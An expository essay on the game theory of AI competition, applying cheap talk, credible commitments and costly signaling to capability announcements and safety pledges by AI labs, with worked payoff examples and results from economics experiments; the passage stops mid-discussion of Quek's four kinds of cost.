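# Credible commitments and cheap talk in AI competition: capability announcements and safety pledges

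## Background: what an announcement can do in a technology race

Companies that develop advanced AI tell the public a good deal about what their models can do, what they will build next and what they promise to refrain from. Rivals, governments and investors have to decide how much of it to believe, usually before they can check. On April 7, 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and in the same announcement declined to release it to the general public. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the model, the company explained that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and that a limited set of partners would use it for defense. The same day the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest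 American banks to an urgent meeting about the danger, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Two days later software shares fell, as Reuters reported in *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026). And on April 14 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, unveiled a cybersecurity model of its own, which Reuters covered in *OpenAI GPT-5.4-Cyber Joins Anthropic Mythos in AI Cybersecurity Space* (2026). (A week is short for such work, so OpenAI had probably started earlier.)

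Only around 40 companies had access to the model, so few of the people who reacted could have tried it. They were relying on Anthropic's statement, which people who knew the field interpreted differently. The Standard's *Mythos AI alarm bells* quoted David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on technology, who thought the world had to take the threat seriously but added that Anthropic "has a history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos, of the security startup Corridor, accepted that the threat was real but called the presentation a "marketing schtick". Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). One would expect much the same from a company that had needed time to build safeguards as from one that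 had wanted the publicity.

### Why a race makes statements matter

In a technology race, each developer gains from being ahead, but haste creates dangers that may fall on all of them. How fast a developer should go therefore depends on how fast it expects the others to go. Slowing down may suit it well if the others do the same, but if they press on, it will mostly just lose its place. The leading AI companies (known in the field as labs) could in theory slow their progress at any time, as the Los Angeles Times observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But competition has driven much of that progress, and the industry's own proposals for slowing down depend on the labs doing it together.

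*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal model. Two firms each choose a speed of development between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate between zero and one. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk stays the same or increases as that firm gets further above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

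The outcome depends on the size of the risk. At low risk, both firms race. At high risk, racing can't last, and the firms settle into pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety can keep up. In a middle range, technology and profits alone don't determine the outcome. Either racing or pacing can sustain itself, because each firm will race if it expects the other to race and pace if it expects the other to pace. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose speeds and exchange no messages, but an announcement seems most likely to matter in this middle range, where it could change what the firms expect.

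Developers can't watch each other work, which makes it harder to form expectations about a rival. A lab's internal models may be well ahead of anything it has released. Anthropic's staff, for example, had been using an early version of Mythos since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes harder to sustain when a rival sees new capabilities only once a firm deploys them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

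Intentions are even harder to observe. To outsiders, a lab that goes slowly because it wants every lab to do so looks much like one that is waiting for its rivals to slow down so it can get ahead.

### What developers announce, and to whom

AI developers make roughly five kinds of announcements. A capability claim describes what a model can already do, such as Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities. A preannouncement describes a planned model, product or data center well before it exists or is available. The Mythos system card contains a modest one, a statement that Anthropic was developing its next generation of models for general access. A safety pledge is a promise to take precautions. In September 2026, for example, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators access close to that of an employee. A slowdown pledge is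 a promise to develop AI more slowly, and leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace that same month. The fifth kind is a warning of danger. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts one from Amodei's essay that month, about AI agents taking over the entire internet, possibly within six months.

These announcements differ in what an outsider could check when they are made. A capability claim is already true or false, and someone with access to the model could test it. A pledge or plan concerns a choice the company has yet to make, so even complete access to its computers might not show whether it will follow through. Warnings are forecasts, and can go unresolved for years. An announcement can also be of more than one kind. The Mythos announcement was both a warning and a capability claim, so skeptics could see it as an advertisement. Executives' warnings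 have drawn the same suspicion throughout the AI boom, as The Business Times noted in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Each audience has different decisions to make. Rivals choose how fast to go and what to build. Regulators choose whether to step in, and the bank meeting suggests that a warning alone may be enough to prompt them. Investors set a price on the company, and a reputation for safety can be part of what they are buying, as the analyst Carolina Milanesi said of Anthropic's coming stock market listing in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Staff decide whether to join or stay, and they can also make announcements themselves. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the technology. Customers decide what to buy and what to prepare for, and some of the first companies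 with access to Mythos had software of their own to repair.

### Two labs, two choices

The problem can be modeled as a game in which two labs choose at the same time whether to hold back or race, and neither sees the other's choice. The payoffs represent everything a lab cares about, such as profit, safety or prestige. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
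|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, *t* |
| Lab A races | *t*, 0 | 2, 2 |

A lab that races alone gets a payoff of *t*, which can be 1, 3 or 5. The higher *t* is, the more tempting it is to race alone.

Suppose Lab A thinks that Lab B will hold back with probability *p*. If A holds back it can expect 4*p*. If A races it can expect *tp* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is at least as good when

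4*p* ≥ *tp* + 2(1 − *p*), which rearranges to *p* ≥ 2/(6 − *t*).

With *t* = 3 the threshold is 2/3. A lab that sees a 60% chance of the other holding back expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 70% it expects 2.8 from holding back and 2.7 from racing, so it holds back. A ten-point change in one lab's belief about the other reverses its choice, even though no payoffs have changed. With *t* = 1 the threshold drops to 2/5. With *t* = 5 the formula gives a probability of 2, which is impossible. Racing then yields 5 rather than 4 if the other lab holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if it races, so the lab races whatever it believes.

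An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player is doing the best it can, given what the others do. When both labs have *t* = 5, the only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, even though they would get 4 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When both have *t* = 1 or *t* = 3, the game is a stag hunt, which has three equilibria: both hold back, both race, or both randomize. The two lower values differ in what a lab that is going to race wants its rival to do, which bears on honesty. It would like its rival to hold back if *t* is 3, since it then gets 3 instead of 2, but would rather its rival raced too if *t* is 1.

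Researchers have built their models on different assumptions about which value of *t* is realistic. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) summarizes an argument by Askell and colleagues that developers who aim for good outcomes face a prisoner's dilemma whenever responsible development costs anything extra, which corresponds to *t* = 5. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated race in which the unsafe choice has the higher payoff in every round (2.4 against 1.0 if the other company is safe, and 2.0 against 0.6 if it isn't). Unsafe choices also build up the risk of a setback, which threatens only the winner and only at the end of the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the value depends on the size of the shared danger. Their low-risk case resembles *t* = 5 and their middle range resembles *t* = 3. The small game has no equivalent of their high-risk case, because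 a lab that holds back alone gets 0 here, so racing is always the better response to a racer.

None of this measures *t* for an actual company. Its leaders have some idea of how tempted they are. Their rivals have to guess.

### Types, messages and doubt

A player's type is what it knows about itself that others don't. In the small game, a lab's type is its value of *t*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the idea to two states, one of which may gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. Only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. A type can also describe ability, such as how good a lab's unreleased model is.

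Uncertainty about a rival's intentions can cause an arms race even when the rival is very unlikely to be set on arming. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries that each decide whether to arm without knowing the other's type, meaning how inclined it is to arm. Nearly all types would prefer that neither country armed, but a very few arm no matter what. Those few give the next most aggressive types a reason to arm as a precaution, which gives milder types a reason to arm too. Under some conditions, this continues until every type arms.

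The same thing happens between the two labs if *t* can be anything from 3 to 4.1, with all values equally likely. One type in eleven has *t* above 4 and will race regardless, so *p* is at most 10/11. At that probability the formula tells every lab with *t* above 3.8 to race. Now at most 8 in 11 hold back, and every lab with *t* above 3.25 should race. That leaves fewer than one in four, and at those odds no lab in the range holds back. Both labs race and get 2, though ten types in eleven would have preferred 4 each. (The spiral needs this fine gradation. If the only types are *t* = 3 and *t* = 5, and the second is rare, the first can go on holding back.)

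The standard tool for analyzing what a lab's announcements can achieve is the signaling game, which Sobel (2007) sets out in *Signaling Games*. A sender knows its own type and chooses a message. A receiver sees the message but not the type, revises its beliefs and acts. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the receiver learns the type exactly. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing. Other equilibria fall between these two.

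Suppose Lab B has *t* = 3 and thinks there is a 60% chance that Lab A also has *t* = 3 and a 40% chance that it has *t* = 5. Even if every A with *t* = 3 holds back, *p* is only 0.6, and B races. Now suppose A can announce "we will hold back" before the two labs choose. If only the *t* = 3 type would say so, the announcement makes B certain that A has *t* = 3, and B holds back. If both types would say so, B's belief stays at 60% and it still races. If all of the *t* = 3 labs and half of the *t* = 5 labs would say so, B's belief rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, which is enough for B to hold back. B would still hold back if up to three quarters of the *t* = 5 labs bluffed. But a lab with *t* = 5 gets 5 if B believes it and 2 if B doesn't, so all of them will bluff if there is no penalty for it. An announcement is cheap talk if it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, binds no one, and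 can't be checked at the time, though Baliga and Sjöström show that even cheap talk can sometimes stop an arms race.

### Pledges and credible commitments

A pledge is a public statement that a company or state will do something or refrain from it, such as "We will hold back." Anyone can make one. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others expect its maker to carry out, because doing so will be in the maker's interest or because breaking it will be impossible. Suppose lab B believes lab A's pledge to hold back and is holding back itself. If A has *t* = 3, it gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. If A has *t* = 5, it gets 4 by keeping its word and 5 by breaking it. The same pledge is therefore a credible commitment only from a lab with *t* = 3.

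Everyday usage blurs the difference between a pledge and a commitment. When Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "committing" to outside evaluators, the company had made a pledge. Whether it was also a commitment in the stricter sense depended on what would happen if Anthropic later changed its mind. Sacks saw this difference when the labs endorsed a slower pace. As Berkowitz reported, he in effect dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the public would know their endorsement had been a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate.

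Anthropic went further than a pledge by actually withholding Mythos. But it stated in a footnote that its safety policy had not required this, so the company could reverse its decision. According to Bloomberg, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to wait until officials had "figured everything out", but that condition is so loose that an outsider would struggle to tell when the company had met or broken it.

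A lab that wants its rival to hold back can therefore try to change either the rival's belief or the temptation *t* itself, and models of announcements study both. It can raise the rival's belief, for instance from 60% to above 2/3, by doing or saying something that a more tempted lab would not. It can change *t* by making a broken promise costly to itself. If racing after a promise reduced a lab's payoff by 2, a temptation of 5 would fall to 3, and a lab that would otherwise have broken its promise would have a reason to keep it.

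## Cheap talk: when a costless statement is believed

A costless pledge leaves a lab's payoffs unchanged, so it can only work by changing what the rival believes. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that people respond to talk even when it is costless, and that a misinformed listener makes mistakes. If those mistakes also hurt the speaker, the speaker has a reason to be honest. Some economists doubt that costless talk can change beliefs, since lying is costless too, but Farrell and Rabin think this view rests on a confusion.

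Farrell and Rabin's "Cheap Talk" gives the example of a worker, Sally, whom a company will put in either a demanding job or an easy one. If the easy job would bore an able Sally and the demanding job would overwhelm a less able one, she tells the company how able she is, and it believes her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, the company learns nothing from her claim to be able. A lab describing its own work is often between these two cases, because its interests only partly match those of its audience.

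### Boasts and vague words

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what happens when a sender knows a fact, a receiver acts on it, and the two want similar but not identical actions. The gap between the actions they want is the sender's bias, *b*.

Suppose a lab has an unreleased model whose capability could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and a customer has to decide how heavily to rely on it. The customer can't test the model and wants its reliance to match the model's capability. The lab wants reliance to exceed capability by *b* = 0.1, but no more, because a customer who gave the model work far beyond its ability would be angry. Each side loses the square of the difference between the actual reliance and the level it wants.

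Exact figures are useless here. If the customer took them at face value, a lab at 0.5 would report 0.6. A customer who knew this would subtract 0.1, so the lab would report 0.7, and so on. Talk can still be informative if the customer only ever draws one of a few conclusions from it, because even the smallest exaggeration available may then be too large to benefit the lab.

Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium has this form: the sender divides the scale into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth is in. (The theorem is correct, though Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the published proof and supplied a new one.)

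Say the lab has two words, "modest" and "strong", with the boundary between them at *x*. A customer who hears "modest" relies on the model at the middle of the lower range, *x*/2. One who hears "strong" relies on it at (1 + *x*)/2. A lab exactly at the boundary has to be indifferent between the two words, so the level it wants must lie halfway between these responses:

*x* + *b* = ½[*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*.

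With *b* = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3 and the customer's two responses are 0.15 and 0.65. A lab at 0.2 would like a reliance of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "modest". A lab at 0.35 would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "strong". The customer should therefore take "strong" to mean anything from 0.3 up.

A third word doesn't fit because the same indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Here that is 0.4, so three ranges would need a scale longer than 1.2. (With *b* = 0.05, three would fit.) As *b* grows, the boundary between the two words falls, and it reaches zero at *b* = 1/4. From then on, even the weakest lab would say "strong", so the word conveys no information.

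Having two words instead of none still cuts the customer's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. The lab's expected loss, measured before it learns how good its model is, falls by the same amount. Crawford and Sobel found that, under some further assumptions, both sides do best on average in the equilibrium with the most ranges.

They need not end up in that equilibrium, however, because there is always another, called babbling, in which the customer ignores whatever the lab says. The lab then has no reason to choose its words with care, so the customer is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. People who share a language start from a statement's ordinary meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

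This is hard to apply to AI companies because the customer has to know *b*, and an outsider can only guess at it. A lab that is raising money may want to look as strong as possible whether or not it is, like the Sally who wants the demanding job regardless. If so, customers learn nothing from its claim to be strong.

### Keeping out of each other's way

Rivals also talk about their plans. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied companies considering a market with room for only one of them. He found that such talk helps them avoid clashing, but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

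An invented example shows how costless announcements can help two labs coordinate, but only partly. Two labs are each considering the same specialized product. If exactly one enters, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Otherwise, both get nothing. Without talk, and with neither lab having any claim to go first, each enters with probability 3/4, so exactly one enters in 37.5% of cases. Now let both announce "in" or "out" beforehand. If the announcements differ, the labs follow them. If they match, each lab again enters with probability 3/4. Each lab wants the better role, so each says "in" 90% of the time, and exactly one enters in 49% of cases. Further rounds of talk bring the figure closer to 50% but never past it.

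It may be better if only one side talks. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a game of this kind in which players' preferences were also private. About 80% of messages about those preferences were truthful, and players earned more when only one of them could speak.

### Two tests for a promise to hold back

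Holding back is a different problem, because the labs need to make the same choice rather than opposite ones. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for a statement of intent. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Suppose Lab A says "I will hold back", and Lab B will hold back too if it believes Lab A. Lab A's payoffs in the small game are as follows.

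| A's temptation *t* | B believes A: A holds back / A races | A races anyway: B holds back / B races | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 2 | No | No |
| 3 | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 4 / 1 | 1 / 2 | Yes | Yes |

With *t* = 5, Lab A wants Lab B to believe its promise so that A can break it. With *t* = 1, a lab that plans to race would prefer that its rival race too, so it has no reason to make a false promise.

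The argument is about *t* = 3, where Lab A would keep its promise if it expected B to believe it. But if A had already decided to race, perhaps because it doubted B, it would still want B to hold back, so it would make the same promise. Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), concluding that even an agreement to cooperate in such a game "conveys no information about what the players will do".

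Farrell and Rabin took this objection seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. The disagreement depends partly on timing. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Farrell's view that the objection is compelling if the speaker chooses a move before choosing a message. It is less clear that the objection holds if the message comes first, because a speaker who expects the listener to believe a promise does best by keeping it.

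Farrell and Rabin apply the same reasoning to two companies that dominate a market, one of which proposes "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine". A lab makes a similar proposal when it offers to slow down if its rivals do. The proposer wants the other company to cut back whether or not it intends to do so itself, so the offer isn't self-signaling. It would be self-signaling if a proposer who cheated ended up sufficiently worse off after the deal collapsed than if nobody had made the offer. Farrell and Rabin also note that antitrust law doesn't treat such talk as harmless, and that the experimental evidence mostly supports the law's position.

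### When the rival might be a committed racer

So far Lab B has known Lab A's payoffs. If it doesn't, Aumann's objection is harder to escape. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) considers two firms deciding whether to adopt a technology that pays off only if both adopt it. One of them has a one-in-five chance of facing costs so high that it would never adopt. If this high-cost firm would lose 1 if the other adopted alone, it admits that its costs are high, and the two firms adopt whenever both would profit. If it would gain 1 instead, it pretends to have low costs. The other firm then learns nothing from its promises, and neither adopts.

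They prove a general result for cases where only one side has private information and the other chooses between two actions. If every type of speaker wants the listener to take the same action, whatever the speaker itself does, talk has no effect in any equilibrium. This is because if one message made the listener more likely to take that action, every type would send it.

In the small game, whether Lab A has *t* = 3 or *t* = 5, it wants B to hold back, so its pledge can't change B's mind. Replacing *t* = 3 with *t* = 1 doesn't make the pledge credible, because although a lab with *t* = 1 has no reason to lie, one with *t* = 5 will copy whatever it says. Credibility depends on what the type that won't cooperate anyway wants its rival to do, as Baliga and Morris point out in a footnote.

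A costless statement can be believed if both sides have private information and both talk. Baliga and Morris give one example, and Baliga and Sjöström base their analysis of arms races on another. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate theirs with three types of country. A very tough one always arms, a normal one arms only if it is almost sure that the other side will, and a fairly tough one wants to do whatever the other side does. All three would like the other side to stay unarmed. A conciliatory message makes the other side least likely to arm, but leaves the sender unsure what it will do. An aggressive message makes the other side more likely to arm, but removes that uncertainty. The fairly tough type cares most about avoiding a mismatch, so it sends the aggressive message, while the other two types send the conciliatory one.

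The messages are informative, even though the most dangerous type sends the same message as the doves. If such types are rare enough, talk can cut the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero. If they aren't rare, relying on talk is risky. Baliga and Sjöström give the historical example of Hitler, who signed treaties he had no intention of keeping, including the 1935 naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British.

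*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models a setting where only one side speaks and some groups always choose conflict. Under standard assumptions, costless messages in this setting are uninformative. They become partly informative if sending them has even a tiny cost, provided that cost burdens some types of sender more than others.

### What people do in experiments

Charness tested Aumann's objection on 252 people in Barcelona, most of them undergraduates. They played ten rounds, with partners changing at random. In the main version, one player in each pair told the other in a written message which move they intended to make, and then both players chose. One of Charness's three stag hunts is the small game with *t* = 3 in different units. Subtracting 50 from each of Charness's payoffs and then dividing by 10 gives the payoffs in the small game.

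In that game, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs with messages and 21% without. In two versions where a player lost more by cooperating alone, the rates with messages were 88% and 86%. If promises had carried no information, as Aumann argued, they should not have affected how often players cooperated.

The students weren't just being nice or feeling bound by their messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent of *t* = 5, 71 of 90 senders promised to cooperate, but only 7 of them did. Both players cooperated in 2 of the 90 pairs.

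Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by making senders choose their move before writing the message. Mutual cooperation was 38%, compared with 88% in the same game when senders wrote the message first and 13% with no messages. The 38% is an average over six groups, of which two cooperated almost all the time and two soon stopped cooperating. By the most cautious statistical test, these results were not significantly different from those without messages.

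Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, found much more support for Aumann. In their main experiment, 160 participants in Manchester played ten rounds against different opponents. Where they could communicate, both players announced their intentions at the same time. In a game with the same pattern as *t* = 3, pairs agreed to cooperate 130 times and both kept the agreement 32 times (25%). In a second game, the safe move paid the same whatever the other player did, so nobody had a reason to mislead, and pairs kept 137 of 148 agreements (93%). Talk still raised overall mutual cooperation in the first game from 5.5% to 18.5%.

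The payoffs alone can't explain why the two studies disagree. Charness reran the Manchester version of the *t* = 3 pattern in Barcelona, with one written message instead of two simultaneous ones, and 84% of pairs cooperated. The number of speakers may be part of the reason. Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, had 136 people play online and looked at the last five of fifteen rounds. In a stag hunt with equal payoffs, both players cooperated 20% of the time without messages, 90% when one player sent a message and 51% when both did. An older experiment that Charness describes found the reverse, with 53% for one-way messages and 90% for two-way ones, but players in that game had no reason to mislead each other.

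Clark and colleagues also tested a game in which talk is self-signaling, as with *t* = 1. Play settled on the safe move, although one would expect talk to work best in such a game. People mostly did what they said they would, but about half of them announced the safe move. The safe outcome paid 900 and the cooperative one only 1,000, so a player needed to be 75% sure the other would cooperate before cooperation was worth the risk. A lab with *t* = 1 in the small game needs to be only 40% sure.

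*Coordination in games with incomplete information* (McDaniel, 2011) comes closest to the position of two labs that don't know each other's type. One player knew whether the pair was playing a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and the other knew only the probability of each. The stag hunts had the same payoffs as the small game, with *t* = 3 in one version and *t* = 1 in the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for racing alone was 6. The informed player could send a message about what they intended to do.

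With 70% odds of a stag hunt, messages raised mutual cooperation from 35% to 85% when *t* was 1 but made no significant difference when *t* was 3. The uninformed player's expected payoffs may explain why. If the informed player cooperates in every stag hunt and never in a prisoner's dilemma, the uninformed player can expect 2.8 from cooperating in either version. Not cooperating yields 1.3 when *t* is 1 and 2.7 when *t* is 3. Cooperating is therefore better by only 0.1 when *t* is 3, so a little doubt about the informed player is enough to make the uninformed player stop cooperating.

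However, McDaniel's 150 participants kept the same partner for sixteen rounds, so some were probably protecting a reputation. That would help explain why messages in the *t* = 1 version also raised cooperation from 6% to 68% when the odds favored a prisoner's dilemma, a case in which theory predicts no effect.

Together, the experiments refute the strong form of Aumann's claim, that promises in such a game carry no information. They support a weaker form, that such promises are fragile and can fail when both sides speak at once, when the speaker has already chosen, or when the listener isn't sure what game the speaker is playing. The participants played for about the price of a meal, and some may simply have disliked lying. It would be unwise to count on that in a company with billions of dollars at stake.

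### Which game the AI race resembles

The argument for *t* = 5 depends on the size of the prize. If the first lab to reach some level of capability gains a lasting lead, a lab gives up a great deal by holding back, while everyone shares the danger it creates by racing. Baliga and Sjöström make a similar point about war. When striking first brings a large advantage, the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, and their results on the value of talk don't apply. If this reading is right, rivals should ignore a bare promise to hold back.

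The case for *t* = 3 is that a disaster would also hurt the lab that caused it, so a lab might prefer a slower race to winning a reckless one, as in the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Lab leaders talk as if they have this preference, and four of them endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. These statements are hardly evidence that *t* = 3, though, because a lab with *t* = 5 would have made them too.

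The case for *t* = 1 is the hardest to make. It requires a lab racing alone to be worse off than if its rivals raced too. That could happen if the lone racer drew all the public anger and regulatory attention, or took all the blame for an accident. Usually, though, a company prefers that its competitors stand still, and Fudenberg and Koh assume this.

So *t* = 3 seems the most plausible of the hopeful readings, but some labs may have *t* = 5, and outsiders can't tell which ones. If B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is such a lab, B can reasonably hold back even if A says nothing, though a pledge may still help by settling which equilibrium the two are in. If B thinks the chance is 40%, a pledge from A alone can't reassure it.

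Whether messages lead to cooperation also depends on who gains from cooperating. When Agranov changed the payoffs so that only one of the two players gained from it, both cooperated 2% of the time without messages and at most 28% of the time with them. Fewer than half of the one-way messages proposed mutual cooperation. If a pause in AI development would let the second-placed lab catch up, the leader may likewise think that only its rival would gain.

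Timing is another problem. A lab that has already paid for its chips and started training its next model may have chosen what to do before it says anything, like the senders whom Charness made choose first. Outsiders often can't tell whether a lab has already chosen.

More than two labs are competing. Suppose there are four, each with *t* = 3, and holding back is worthwhile only if all four do it. If a lab thinks each of its three rivals has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all three will is 73%, which is high enough for the lab to hold back too. If it thinks each rival's chance is 85%, the chance that all three will is 61%, and the lab races.

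## Costly signals: upfront costs, penalties and closed-off options

A reckless lab can copy any pledge that costs nothing. To be believed, a cautious lab therefore has to either do something a reckless one wouldn't copy or make its pledge costly to break. Suppose again that Lab B has *t* = 3 and sees a 60% chance that Lab A is cautious (*t* = 3) and a 40% chance that it is reckless (*t* = 5). If B stays in doubt, it races, and either type of A gets 2. If B holds back, a cautious A gets 4 and a reckless A gets 5. B's trust is therefore worth 2 to a cautious A and 3 to a reckless one.

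Suppose A tries to prove its caution by giving safety research a large sum that it can't get back. A cautious lab would give up to 2 and a reckless lab up to 3. The reckless lab would match any gift the cautious lab was willing to make, so B would learn nothing from such a gift. A gift of 2.5 would even count against A, because only a reckless lab could come out ahead after paying it.

### When a cost tells types apart

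The economist Michael Spence worked out what a costly signal needs in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers can't tell workers who produce 2 from workers who produce 1. He assumed that education adds nothing to what anyone produces, as Quek (2020) notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, but that each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers study because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while the others don't because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

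A signal separates types only if it costs the wrong type more than that type would gain from being believed, and costs the right type less than it would gain. In Spence's job market, both types gain the same amount from being seen as productive, so a suitable difference in cost is enough. Separating types is harder in the AI race because the reckless lab gains more from being trusted (3) than the cautious lab does (2). A signal therefore has to cost the reckless lab more than 3 and the cautious lab less than 2.

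An inspection might show B which kind of lab it faces. Suppose outside inspectors take up staff time and delay a few projects, which lowers a cautious lab's payoff by 1. At a reckless lab they would also find and stop the shortcuts it relies on, which lowers its payoff by 4. The cautious lab accepts the inspection because it gets 4 − 1 = 3, more than the 2 it would get from racing. The reckless lab would get 5 − 4 = 1, so it refuses, and both labs race. But if the reckless lab learned to hide its shortcuts, and the inspection lowered its payoff by less than 3, it would accept too and B would be back to guessing. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the access of an employee, are probably the closest thing to this inspection that AI companies have tried.

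A signal can also stop working because it becomes easier for everyone to send. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this with data from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for freelance work. Employers have traditionally relied on written applications as a costly signal of quality, but large language models have made them much easier to write. A long, careful safety document may be losing its value as evidence of effort for the same reason.

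### Penalties and tied hands

A penalty can make a pledge credible even if it doesn't reveal which type of lab made it. Suppose A loses nothing by making its pledge but loses 1.5 if it then races. If B believes the pledge, a reckless A now gets 4 by holding back and 3.5 by racing, so it holds back. Any penalty above 1 has this effect. Both types will make the pledge, so B still won't know which one it is dealing with, but it doesn't need to, because both will keep their word. A lab that keeps its pledge also loses less than it would with the inspection, because it never incurs the penalty.

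With a penalty between 1 and 2, however, A would still race if it expected B to race, since 2 minus the penalty is better than 0. Both labs could end up racing because neither trusts the other. If the penalty is above 2, A does best by holding back whatever B does, and a B with *t* = 3 then does best by holding back too. But if B turns out to have *t* = 5, it races and A, bound by its pledge, gets 0. A could protect itself with a pledge that lapses if B races, but then mutual distrust can again lead both to race.

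*Demonstrating Restraint* quotes Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, on the paradox in this kind of commitment: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In the small game, A gets B to hold back by making A's own best alternative worse.

The usual names for the two methods come from work on international crises. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between leaders who sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, and leaders who tie their hands by making it costly to go back on their word later. Leaders can do this by making a threat in public, so that voters will punish them if they don't carry it out. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, Fearon's distinction cleared up a common confusion between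 signaling and commitment. Tying hands changes what the sender will do, whereas a sunk cost can only reveal what the sender is like.

Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this raises the risk of war, presumably because a leader who has attached a penalty to backing down is less likely to do so. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffs in the model doesn't seem to rule them out in every real crisis. Slantchev (2005) offers one possible explanation in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. Mobilizing an army costs money whatever happens, but it also ties a leader's hands by raising the chance of winning a war. When a signal does both, leaders can bluff in equilibrium.

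It is less clear how much audience costs matter in practice. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. That study concerned threats. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, cites a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that found audience costs could make promises of restraint credible.

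### Four kinds of cost

Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, argued that Fearon's two methods belong to a set of four. The sender can incur a cost immediately or later, and its later conduct may or may not change that cost. The table applies each of the four combinations to a reckless Lab A, with a cost of 1.5 and a rival that believes its pledge.

| Kind of cost | When A pays | Does keeping the pledge spare A the cost? | A's payoff: holds back / races |
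|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | 2.5 / 3.5 |
| Installment | Later | No | 2.5 / 3.5 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, A never pays | 4 / 3.5 |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, A gets it back | 4 / 3.5 |

Installment costs are payments that the sender must make in the future regardless of what it does. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, building the base is a sunk cost, and running it for years afterwards is an installment cost. If the sender could stop paying, it would need another commitment to make its promise to pay credible.

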